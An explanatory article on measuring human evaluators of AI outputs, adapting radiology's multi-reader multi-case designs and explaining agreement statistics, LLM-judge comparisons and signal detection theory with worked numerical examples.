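# Using multi-reader multi-case designs to measure human evaluators of AI outputs

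## What is a multi-reader multi-case study, and how would one look for AI outputs?

In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several people judge the same set of cases under two or more conditions, and the statistical analysis treats both the people and the cases as samples from larger populations. The design comes from radiology, where the "readers" are doctors, the "cases" are patients' images and the conditions are, for example, two kinds of scanner. Developers of language models also pay people to judge outputs, by scoring answers, picking the better of two answers or deciding whether an answer is harmful. The results can depend on which people did the judging and which answers they saw.

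Suppose five people each score the answers of two models, A and B, to the same 100 prompts. Model A's answer gets the higher score in 280 of the 500 comparisons, or 56%, but the count varies by person: 70, 62, 54, 50 and 44 out of 100. If an analyst treats the comparisons as 500 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 60%, which favours A. Whoever commissioned the study probably wants to know whether other people would also prefer A, and there are only five observations on that question, one per person. An interval computed from the five percentages runs from about 43% to 69%, so a different five people could plausibly have preferred B. Even this wider interval ignores the chance involved in which prompts were chosen. Everyone saw the same 100, so if those happened to suit A, all five percentages rose together. An MRMC analysis accounts for chance in the selection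 of both people and prompts.

### The parts of the design

An evaluator is a person who judges AI outputs; radiologists call this person a reader. A case is the unit that the study samples and shows to evaluators. It is an output, or a prompt when the study compares the outputs of several models. Conditions are what the study compares, such as two models, two interfaces or two sets of instructions. Radiologists call them "modalities" or "treatments". The reference label is the answer that the study treats as correct for a case, and it must come from a source other than the evaluators under study. In cancer screening, it might be a biopsy result.

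In a fully crossed design, every evaluator judges every case under every condition. The example above is fully crossed, so five people scoring two models on 100 prompts produce 1,000 scores. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes a "split-plot" version, in which the researcher divides evaluators and cases into groups and each evaluator judges only their own group's cases, under every condition. With two groups, this halves the number of judgments.

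Crossing makes the difference between two conditions easier to measure because variation that affects both conditions largely cancels. *DBM method background*, a textbook chapter on one of the standard analyses, gives an analogy from Robert Wagner. Someone on shore measures the heights of the masts of two boats side by side in rough water. Each height varies a lot, but the difference between them stays fairly steady because the same waves lift both boats. Similarly, a hard set of cases lowers the scores under both conditions but leaves the difference between them largely unchanged.

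The same chapter distinguishes random factors from fixed ones, and the analysis depends on this distinction. A factor is random if its levels stand for a larger population, and fixed if the conclusions concern only the levels in the study. Conditions are fixed because a study compares particular scanners, not a random sample of all possible scanners. Readers and cases are usually random, but the analyst can choose to treat either as fixed. If both are random, the conclusions extend to new readers and new cases. If readers are fixed, the conclusions extend only to new cases read by the same readers, and if cases are fixed, only to new readers of the same cases. For AI, the right choice depends on the use. A company could reasonably treat its evaluators as fixed if a permanent team of five experts makes every judgment, but not if it hires five people to represent its users.

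### Why radiology needed it

In the 1940s American health officials were X-raying large groups of people for tuberculosis, and they disagreed about whether miniature films could replace full-size ones. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, analysed a study much like the five-person example, in which five experts independently read four types of chest film from some 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution. On the full-size celluloid film, the usual standard, one reader called fewer than 60 people positive and another called 100.

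The best alternative to the full-size film depended on the reader. One did best on large paper negatives, one on the stereo film and two on 35-millimetre film, while the fifth did equally well on all three. The readers also disagreed with themselves. On the three alternative films, Reader N missed between 24% and 30% of the cases that N had called positive on the full-size film. But N also read the full-size films twice, and in the first reading missed 22% of the cases N found in the second, so most of the films' apparent weakness was inconsistency in the reader.

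Yerushalmy's remedy was to pool the readings. Each person had four films, each read by five readers, and Yerushalmy counted a person as positive if at least 11 of these 20 readings were positive. Sixty-two people met this standard, so the maximum number of positive readings on them was 310 for each film type. The actual number was 259 for each of the three alternatives and 250 for the full-size film, so no type was superior. In *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques*, an editorial in the same issue, Weber (1947) concluded that the problem was "not film quality or size but film reading". A weakness of the pooled standard is that it came from the same readers it was used to assess.

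Nearly half a century later, Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, gave 79 mammograms to 108 radiologists from 50 randomly chosen US centres to measure how much readers varied. Biopsies or two years of follow-up established which women had cancer. Across the profession, the share of cancers that a radiologist caught varied by at least 40 percentage points, and the share of healthy women whom a radiologist would have sent for biopsy varied by at least 45 points. The AUC, which measures skill separately from how readily a radiologist recommends a biopsy, varied by as much as 11%. These figures suggest that radiologists differed in skill, but much more in how readily they recommended a biopsy.

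Readings of this kind are correlated within cases and within readers. Most readers tend to overlook the same small lesions, and an experienced reader tends to do better across the whole series, according to *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*. The review says the design is popular because, once one radiologist has read 20 cases, having a second radiologist read the same 20 adds more information than having the first read another 20. These studies are small by the standards of AI evaluation. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical one has four to ten radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it.

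### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers how to test computer-assisted detection, software that marks suspicious areas of an image for a doctor. The guidance is explicitly nonbinding, although *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the MRMC design as an FDA requirement. For some of these devices, federal rules do require the maker to show that the software improves readers' performance, and the FDA recommends using an MRMC study to do so.

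The usual study compares doctors reading with the software to doctors reading without it. The FDA recommends an MRMC analysis whether or not the design is fully crossed, and notes that full crossing gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. It asks the maker to write down the hypotheses, performance measures and success criteria in advance, and to justify the number of readers as well as the number of cases. The readers should resemble the doctors who will use the product, which a few colleagues from one clinic may not. The order of readers, cases and conditions should be random. If readers see the same cases again in a later session, at least four weeks should pass between sessions so that they forget the images. In one suggested procedure, each reader first makes the decision that matters in practice, such as whether to call the patient back, and then gives a rating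 on a finer scale.

The reference standard may be a biopsy, a later examination or the opinion of a panel of clinicians. If it is a panel, the FDA asks how many members it had, what their qualifications and instructions were, and how the maker combined their opinions when they disagreed. The confidence intervals should account for that disagreement where appropriate. Panel members should not also serve as readers in the study.

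Reader training covers the device, the study procedure and the rating scale. Many doctors never use such a scale in ordinary work. The FDA recommends that readers practise on a representative mix of normal and abnormal cases from outside the test set. Adding extra diseased cases to the test set makes a study cheaper, but the FDA warns that readers who notice how many there are may change the way they read.

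All of this advice concerns doctors. The description of *iMRMC*, FDA's free analysis software, extends the methods to any setting in which clinicians interpret data to make clinical decisions. The calculations would work just as well on scores from people who judge chatbots. Experiments on those people would be needed to find out whether the other lessons apply to them, such as how long people remember a case or how much training they need.

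### Three places where people judge AI outputs

In the simplest use of human evaluators, people score outputs for quality, accuracy or tone, and researchers average the scores. Panels are often very small. *Clash of Languages (2026)*, which studied whether models' political leanings change with the language of the prompt, had three raters, a panel the paper itself calls small. Two of them scored the English passages, and Spanish, Greek and Russian had one rater each. With a single Greek rater, a difference between Greek and English scores could come from the passages or from the person. *Flaw or Artifact? (2025)* collected 10,800 labels, all from three undergraduates at one university, and settled disagreements by majority vote. That many labels can give a precise measure of these three students' judgments, but they are weak evidence of how other people would judge the same outputs. *TELEVAL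 (2025)*, a benchmark for Chinese speech models, gave each of its subsets a separate panel of three, so differences between panels can affect any comparison between subsets. The last two studies used their panels to check an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models, and a small panel is less of a problem for that purpose.

Preference labelling supplies the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. A labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A labeller's habits, such as a taste for long answers, can therefore carry over to the language model. It is less clear that preferences have reference labels. Gallas separates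 evaluations that can be checked against the truth from opinions that "have no right answer", and *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* likewise distinguishes reader studies from surveys of whether clinicians "like" a product. Preference labels include both factual judgments, such as which of two solutions contains an arithmetic error, and matters of taste, such as which of two poems is more pleasing.

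Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out whether it will produce something harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged to have produced a harmful output, so it depends on how strict the judge is. If one judge flags 30 of 200 outputs and another flags 60 of the same 200, the attack success rate is 15% according to the first judge and 30% according to the second.

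### Fitting the design to these uses

"Human evaluation" covers at least three different aims, and each of them fills the slots of the design differently.

| | Measuring evaluators | Measuring models through evaluators | Measuring whose outputs are harder to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Interface or instructions | Model | Model |
| Case | Output (for preferences, a pair of outputs), the same under every condition | Prompt; each model gives its own output | Prompt; each model gives its own output |
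| Reference label | One per case, valid under every condition | Not needed for an average score | One per output, so it can differ between models |
| Figure of merit (the number that sums up one evaluator under one condition) | AUC, or hit rate and false-alarm rate | Average score, win rate or share judged harmful | AUC, computed separately for each model |
| Example: rating outputs | Do people catch more factual errors when the interface shows sources? | Which model's answers get higher scores? | Whose factual errors do people overlook? |
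| Example: preference labelling | Do new instructions help labellers pick the correct solution? | Which model's responses do labellers prefer? | For which model's pairs of responses do labellers more often pick the wrong one? |
| Example: red-team judging | Does a written definition of harm help judges find harmful outputs? | Which model has the lower attack success rate? | Whose harmful outputs slip past the judges? |

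Measuring evaluators is the closest match to the medical design. Suppose a company wants to know whether people find more errors when an LLM judge's comments appear beside each answer. The evaluators see the same answers with and without the comments, as radiologists see the same images with and without the software's marks. The comments don't change whether an answer is correct, so the same reference labels can be used for both conditions.

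### The reference label changes with the model

Imaging studies often have the same radiologists read the same patients, so that, as *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* puts it, the only difference is the diagnostic test. A patient who has a tumour has it whichever scanner is used. When the conditions being compared are AI models, the cases no longer match in this way, because two models given the same prompt produce different texts, and one may be correct while the other is false. Each output therefore needs its own reference label.

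This changes the meaning of the AUC. A higher AUC means a better scanner, because doctors using it are better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. For a model, the AUC is the probability that an evaluator rates a randomly chosen bad output as worse than a randomly chosen good one from the same model. It measures how well people can tell that model's bad outputs from its good ones, but not how many are bad. If model A gives 10 bad answers to 100 prompts, all of them subtly bad, evaluators might reach an AUC of 0.75. If model B gives 40 bad answers to 100 prompts, most of them blatantly bad, evaluators might reach 0.95. Someone who compared these AUCs as they would compare scanners would choose model B, which fails four times as often.

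The AUC is still useful here because subtle errors are dangerous in their own way, and a buyer may want to know about them. But to find out which model is better, a study should compare average scores, win rates or the share of bad outputs. It can keep the rest of the design, with the same evaluators and prompts and an analysis that treats both as random.

The changing label also reduces precision. A crossed study is precise partly because the two conditions share sources of difficulty, but two models share only the prompt, not the output that people judge. Scores for the two models will probably be less correlated than scores for two images of one patient, though how much less has to be measured. Researchers also can't balance good and bad cases as radiologists do. Radiologists can choose 50 patients with cancer and 50 without, and the balance holds for both scanners. A set of prompts that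 draws 50 harmful outputs from one model may draw two from a safer one, which is far too few for a usable AUC.

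## What does annotator agreement measure, and what does it miss?

Annotator agreement is the extent to which different people give the same label or score to the same case. AI researchers, who call these people "annotators" or "raters", usually check human evaluation by collecting several labels per case and calculating an agreement statistic. The statistic measures only how consistent the evaluators are with each other, though researchers treat a high value as a sign of good labels. Evaluators can all give the same wrong label, and a comparison of two models can be very uncertain even if everyone agrees.

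### Current practice

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers on long-form text generation from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Among papers that gave these numbers, the median study had three evaluators and 170 cases. Of the papers with more than one evaluator, 51% reported agreement. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Only 6% described filtering out poor data, for example with attention checks, easy questions that catch people who are not reading. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a given difference.

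Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the evaluators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but their training for only 18.7%. Authors also described their methods less fully when people were evaluating models than when they were building datasets.

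*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) is fairly typical. Three people judged each pair of interfaces, a majority vote decided the winner, and the paper reported a kappa of 0.525. *SHOE* (2026), which tested an automatic similarity score against human ratings, had five people rate each case. It justified that number by the standard error of a case's average rating, which was 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That standard error describes the precision of a single case's average, but the paper's main result was a correlation of 0.80 between the automatic score and the human ratings across 500 cases. The correlation's 95% interval, from 0.77 to 0.83, accounts for chance in which cases were selected but not in which people rated them.

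Many researchers treat agreement as evidence of quality. *Flaw or Artifact?* took high agreement among its three students as a sign of the "overall quality and consistency" of their labels. *RAVEL* (2026) hired 36 experts to score writing by language models and chose the five who agreed most with the others to re-check all the labels.

Some datasets also leave out who gave which label. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used a benchmark of code summaries that lists three scores per summary, from a pool of nine people, without identifying them, so an analyst cannot tell whether one person was strict throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that did and did not track each rater across cases. Tracking raters gave higher p-values, which suggests that ignoring their identities can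 make a result look more certain than it is. On one dataset, tracking raters also raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100.

### How the statistics work

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which evaluators give the same label. Some of it is due to chance, since two people who flag half of all outputs at random will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two evaluators sort cases into categories:

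$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each evaluator assigned labels at random but used each label at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two evaluators.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

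$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores for the same case, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from the whole study. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, it is usually 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is often the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha works for any number of evaluators, even if some skipped cases.

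The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It adds a breakdown of where the variation comes from. One common version is:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The case variance reflects differences between the outputs, and the evaluator variance reflects differences in strictness. The residual variance covers everything else, including one person's unusual reaction to one output. If these variances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the ICC is 0.5/1.0, or 0.5. Another version measures only whether evaluators order the outputs in the same way, so it omits the evaluator variance and equals 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The ICC can also be calculated for the average of several people's scores. With five evaluators, the evaluator and residual variances are divided by five, and the ICC of the average is 0.5/0.6,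 or about 0.83.

Researchers usually compare these statistics with fixed cut-offs. In *Multi-Reader, Multi-Modality Studies*, a lecture for radiology researchers, Blume calls a kappa above 0.75 excellent and one below 0.40 poor. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement. Fixed cut-offs are risky because kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the evaluators.

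### Perfect agreement and poor detection

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are harmful. Two evaluators catch the same two, miss the same eight and correctly pass the other 90. They agree on every output, so kappa is 1, but their hit rate is 20%. This could happen if, for example, the eight they missed contained dangerous drug doses that neither was trained to recognise. Adding a third evaluator with the same gap in knowledge would leave kappa at 1, and a majority vote would still miss the same eight. *RAVEL* chose people to re-check labels by how well they agreed with the others. In this example, that method would favour these two evaluators over a colleague who caught all 10.

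Suppose two other evaluators both say "safe" on 90 of the 100 outputs, and each flags a different five of the remaining ten. Their raw agreement is 90%. But each of them passes 95% of the outputs, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

If the 10 outputs they flagged are exactly the 10 harmful ones, each evaluator has a hit rate of 50% and no false alarms, and together they catch all the harmful outputs. The pair with a kappa of −0.05 is then much better at finding harm than the pair with a kappa of 1. If the 10 flagged outputs were all harmless, kappa would still be −0.05, but both evaluators would have missed every harmful output.

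### The prevalence effect

Kappa is so low in the second example partly because flags are rare, a problem called the prevalence effect. When nearly every output gets the same label, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa down to zero. If two evaluators had agreed on 45 flags and 45 passes, and each had flagged five outputs that the other passed, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

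*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives a real example, although its judges were two AI classifiers that screen questions to a chatbot. The table compares this example with the three invented pairs.

| | Both flag | Only first flags | Only second flags | Both pass | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two harmful outputs caught | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 100% | 1.00 |
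| No flags in common | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Flags common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Kraus and Kroll's classifiers | 64 | 23 | 988 | 6,720 | 87% | 0.09 |

The second classifier flagged about 12 times as many questions as the first. Even two equally skilled judges will disagree if one is stricter, so the low kappa does not show whether one classifier was better. Kraus and Kroll needed outside evidence to choose between them, so they asked 80 people about a sample of the disputed questions.

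The effect also appears when people score AI outputs. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained evaluators score each of 5,364 answers from nine language models, and removed evaluators who repeatedly failed attention checks. All three evaluators gave the same conciseness score 88% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15. For completeness, they gave the same score 67% of the time, but alpha was 0.47. The conciseness scores therefore look more reliable than the completeness scores by raw agreement, but less reliable by alpha.

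Kraus and Kroll advise using chance-corrected statistics instead of percentage agreement. Spiliopoulou and colleagues report both, citing known problems with chance correction when most labels are the same. Their data show why both are useful. When a more expert team scored 210 of the answers, the original evaluators' conciseness scores fell within the range of the experts' scores 95% of the time. But the two teams' average conciseness scores had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.47 for completeness. If nearly every answer deserves a high score, evaluators can usually be right without being able to identify the few that don't. The low alpha was a sign of this weakness, which raw agreement did not show.

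Alpha can be negative even when raters' scores are close together. In *MedTutor*, Jang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to score, from 1 to 5, teaching material that language models had written from 50 patient reports. For the explanatory text written by Llama 3.3, the radiologists' scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time and identical 50% of the time. Alpha was −0.23, which Jang and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement. But the same scores had a positive correlation (0.33) and a positive average kappa between pairs of radiologists (0.38).

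A likely explanation is that the scores fell in a narrow range and the radiologists differed in strictness. If one person gives every text a 4 and another gives every text a 5, their scores are never more than a point apart, but alpha is close to −1. So it isn't safe to conclude from the −0.23 alone that the radiologists had opposite views of the material, or from the 94% alone that they could reliably tell good texts from bad ones.

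### Agreement as a yardstick for LLM judges

Researchers also use agreement to decide whether an LLM judge can replace people. They usually pool several people's scores into one label, such as the median, and measure how well the judge agrees with it. If the judge agrees with the pooled label about as well as people agree with each other, the researchers may conclude that the judge is as good as a person.

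He and colleagues tested this reasoning on three software benchmarks. Three people had scored each of 1,163 code summaries, six had scored each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a code change), and nine had scored the readability of 124 pieces of code.

The usual comparison favours the judge because a median of several scores is less noisy than one person's score, and so easier to agree with. On readability, the model Mistral Large agreed with the median at an alpha of 0.28, while the nine people agreed with each other at only 0.23. He and colleagues then held out each person in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the rest. The people now reached 0.40, which put them ahead of the judge, although the difference was not statistically significant. Across all cases, the best judge from each original study scored below this matched human baseline on every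 criterion. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

Selecting cases because people disagreed on them is bound to lower those people's measured agreement, which can make an AI judge look especially good by comparison. On summaries where all three people gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java code and 0.41 for Python, while agreement among the people was close to zero. To measure the selection effect, He and colleagues put one person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so its original lead was not evidence that it judges better than people.

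He and colleagues also propose a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which random scoring gets 0 and a judge that agrees with people as closely as they typically agree with each other gets 1. It gives more weight to cases on which people agree. For one criterion, contested commit messages made up 50% of the cases but only 17% of the weight. CodeVisionary, a judge that combines several cooperating AI agents, scored 1.13 on readability. He and colleagues warn that a score above 1 means only that a judge is closer to the human scores than people are to each other. A judge that shared the panel's mistakes would also score well.

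Their confidence intervals come from resampling the cases, not the annotators. For the code summaries, resampling the annotators properly is impossible because the dataset does not identify them.

### What agreement is good for

Researchers can calculate agreement without a reference label as soon as two people have judged the same outputs, even when the correct label is hard to establish or doesn't exist.

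Agreement is also good for detecting unclear instructions. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that low agreement can be a sign of ambiguous criteria or an overloaded task as well as careless evaluators. On matters of taste, it may also reflect legitimate differences of opinion. In *MedTutor*, alpha was low for multiple-choice questions from both models (−0.16 and 0.11), and Jang and colleagues concluded that the radiologists might need more detailed guidelines. In Mei and colleagues' survey, the coders independently labelled 10 papers, discussed their disagreements, refined the definitions and tried again on five more papers before starting the main task.

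Pursuing agreement for its own sake can make labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who worked so hard for agreement when classifying violence on television that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders had agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted.

The strongest argument for measuring agreement is that low reliability limits what any study can show. If errors are independent, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for drawings by AI models, gives figures from an earlier study in which 50 people rated the creativity of 11,075 drawings. The correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing was 0.39. Even a perfect measure of creativity could therefore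 reach a correlation of only about 0.62 with one person's ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

Using eight ratings per drawing raises the reliability from 0.39 to 0.84 and the upper limit on the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.92. *PainterBench* applied this formula to a pilot of 30 drawings and chose 12 ratings per drawing. Someone who would otherwise default to three raters could check that number the same way.

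Averaging removes only the errors that people make independently. According to the review, a preference for long answers can be very stable even when length has nothing to do with correctness. If all the evaluators share that preference, adding more evaluators makes the average more reliable but no more accurate.

### The difference between two conditions

Even if evaluators are accurate and consistent, agreement does not measure how precisely a study has compared two models. Suppose three people compare models A and B on 20 prompts, and all three prefer A on the same 12 and B on the other eight. Kappa is 1, but the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate on new prompts, judged by the same people, runs from about 36% to 81%, so B could well be the better model. If all three instead preferred A on the same 1,200 of 2,000 prompts and B on the rest, kappa would still be 1, but the interval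 would run from about 58% to 62%.

The models can also differ clearly when agreement is low. An evaluator who scores every answer one point lower than everyone else reduces both alpha and the first version of the ICC. In a fully crossed design, this strictness cancels out of the difference between the models, but an evaluator who is harsh only on model B changes that difference. Agreement statistics do not distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

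Radiologists directly estimate the uncertainty of the difference between two conditions. Blume describes a study in which 20 readers judged 70 breast MRI cases with and without software. The average AUC was 0.819 with the software and 0.792 without it. The analysis treated the readers as random and gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.004 to 0.059 for the difference, so the software may not have helped. A kappa for the same readings could not have shown this, because it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the difference, which matters in any comparison of two scanners or two language models.

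## How does signal detection theory separate an evaluator's skill from their strictness?

Agreement statistics fall whether evaluators differ in skill or only in strictness. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), the theory dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to radar, medical diagnosis and policing. The paper uses it to study people who decide whether posts break a platform's rules.

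*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that disagreements between radiologists in the 1940s went unexplained until researchers found that differences in strictness partly caused them. Radiologists then received instructions to search all the images for anything suspicious, then re-examine only the suspicious images and require more evidence.

### The model

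Signal detection theory represents an evaluator's impression of how bad an output is as a single number, called the evidence. Bad outputs usually produce more evidence than good ones, but the ranges overlap because a subtle error can look fine and a correct but unusual answer can look wrong. In the standard version, the evidence from good outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distribution for bad outputs has the same shape but a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d-prime").

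The evaluator flags every output whose evidence exceeds a threshold, *t*. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of bad outputs above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of good outputs above it. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and let z be its inverse, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.841) = 1. Then *H* = Φ(d′ − *t*) and *F* = Φ(−*t*). Subtracting the z-values cancels the threshold and leaves a measure of skill:

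$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The average of the two z-values, with its sign reversed, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right] = t - \frac{d'}{2}$$

A d′ of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell bad outputs from good ones. A *c* of 0 means the evaluator misses bad outputs as often as they wrongly flag good ones. An evaluator with a negative *c* needs less evidence to flag an output, so they are strict with the model. Psychologists call a negative *c* "liberal", because the person readily says yes, and a positive one "conservative".

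### Two evaluators with the same skill

Suppose evaluators A and B each judge 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones. A has a hit rate of 0.841 and a false-alarm rate of 0.159, and B's rates are 0.977 and 0.500.

| | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Evaluator B | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Average of A's and B's rates | 91 | 33 | 79% | 1.78 | −0.45 |

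d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 for A and 2 − 0 = 2 for B, so they are equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones, but B is stricter. If their errors are otherwise independent, they agree on about 66% of the outputs. Chance agreement is 50%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. Two evaluators who both had A's rates would reach 0.47, so the difference in strictness accounts for about 0.14 of the shortfall from perfect agreement, and ordinary errors account for the rest.

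A manager who saw B's lower accuracy, 50 false alarms and poor agreement with A might retrain B to recognise bad outputs. That would address the wrong problem, because B already recognises them as well as A does. B needs to learn how sure to be before flagging one. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar case in factories, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, which calls for different remedies than failing perception does.

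### How strict should an evaluator be?

The best criterion depends on how common bad outputs are and what each kind of error costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula in terms of β, the likelihood of the evidence at the threshold if the output is bad divided by its likelihood if the output is good:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{V_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

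Here *V* is the value of a correct decision and *C* the cost of a wrong one. With equal variances, β equals $e^{c\,d'}$, so the best criterion is:

$$c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

When half the outputs are bad, A's criterion is ideal if misjudging a bad output is as serious as misjudging a good one, and B's is ideal if it is about 7.4 times as serious. A flags outputs that are more likely than not to be bad, while B flags any output with more than a 12% chance of being bad. B's criterion could be right for a first screening but wrong for a final decision.

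The best criterion can also look surprisingly lenient. If only 10% of outputs are bad, and missing a bad output is as serious as flagging a good one, an evaluator with a d′ of 2 should have a *c* of about 1.10. They would then catch 46% of the bad outputs and flag 2% of the good ones. If missing a bad output is 20 times as serious, *c* should be about −0.40, and they would catch 92% of the bad outputs but flag 27% of the good ones. Evaluators told only to flag harmful outputs have to guess how serious each error is, and they may guess differently.

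The formula also shows that strictness can depend on skill. If the stakes make B's criterion ideal, an evaluator with a d′ of 1 should have a *c* of −2, and would flag 93% of good outputs. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found a similar pattern among radiologists. They analysed more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. The radiologists treated a missed diagnosis as worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones diagnosed pneumonia more often. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes this as an optimal response and warns that forcing everyone to the same diagnosis rate could make outcomes worse. Likewise, telling an unskilled evaluator to flag less could increase harmful misses.

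### The ROC curve

A plain "flag" or "pass" gives information about one threshold, but graded ratings give information about several. Suppose an evaluator with a d′ of 2 rates 100 bad and 100 good outputs from 1 (clearly fine) to 4 (clearly bad):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 2 | 14 | 34 | 50 |
| Good outputs | 50 | 34 | 14 | 2 |

If only a 4 counts as a flag, the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.02. If a 3 also counts, the rates are 0.84 and 0.16, the same as A's. If a 2 counts as well, they are 0.98 and 0.50, the same as B's. A scale with *r* ratings gives *r* − 1 pairs of rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve runs through these pairs, plotted with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. A and B are at different positions on the same curve. Skill determines how high the curve is, and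 strictness determines an evaluator's position along it.

The AUC is the area under this curve, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Because it is also the chance that a random bad output seems worse than a random good one, it can be calculated from d′. The difference in evidence between two such outputs has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so if the variances are equal:

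$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A d′ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92. Joining the three points in the example with straight lines gives 0.90, because the lines cut off part of the area under the curve. Stanislaw and Todorov generally prefer to fit a smooth curve.

### Why averaging people's rates understates their skill

Researchers often describe a group by averaging its members' hit rates and false-alarm rates. For A and B, the averages are 0.909 and 0.330, which give a d′ of 1.78, lower than either evaluator's. This happens because an ROC curve bends outwards, so the midpoint between two points on it lies below the curve. The underestimate grows with the difference in strictness. Two evaluators with a d′ of 2 and criteria of −1 and +1 would have a pooled d′ of only 1.28. Averaging their separate d′ values would give the correct value of 2.

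*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) argues that this mistake favours AI in comparisons with doctors. It cites a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI reported such averages. A diagnostic AI system usually produces a score, so researchers can draw its whole ROC curve, which the averaging does not affect. But averaging reduces the doctors' results to a single point, which can fall below the AI's curve even if the doctors are just as skilled.

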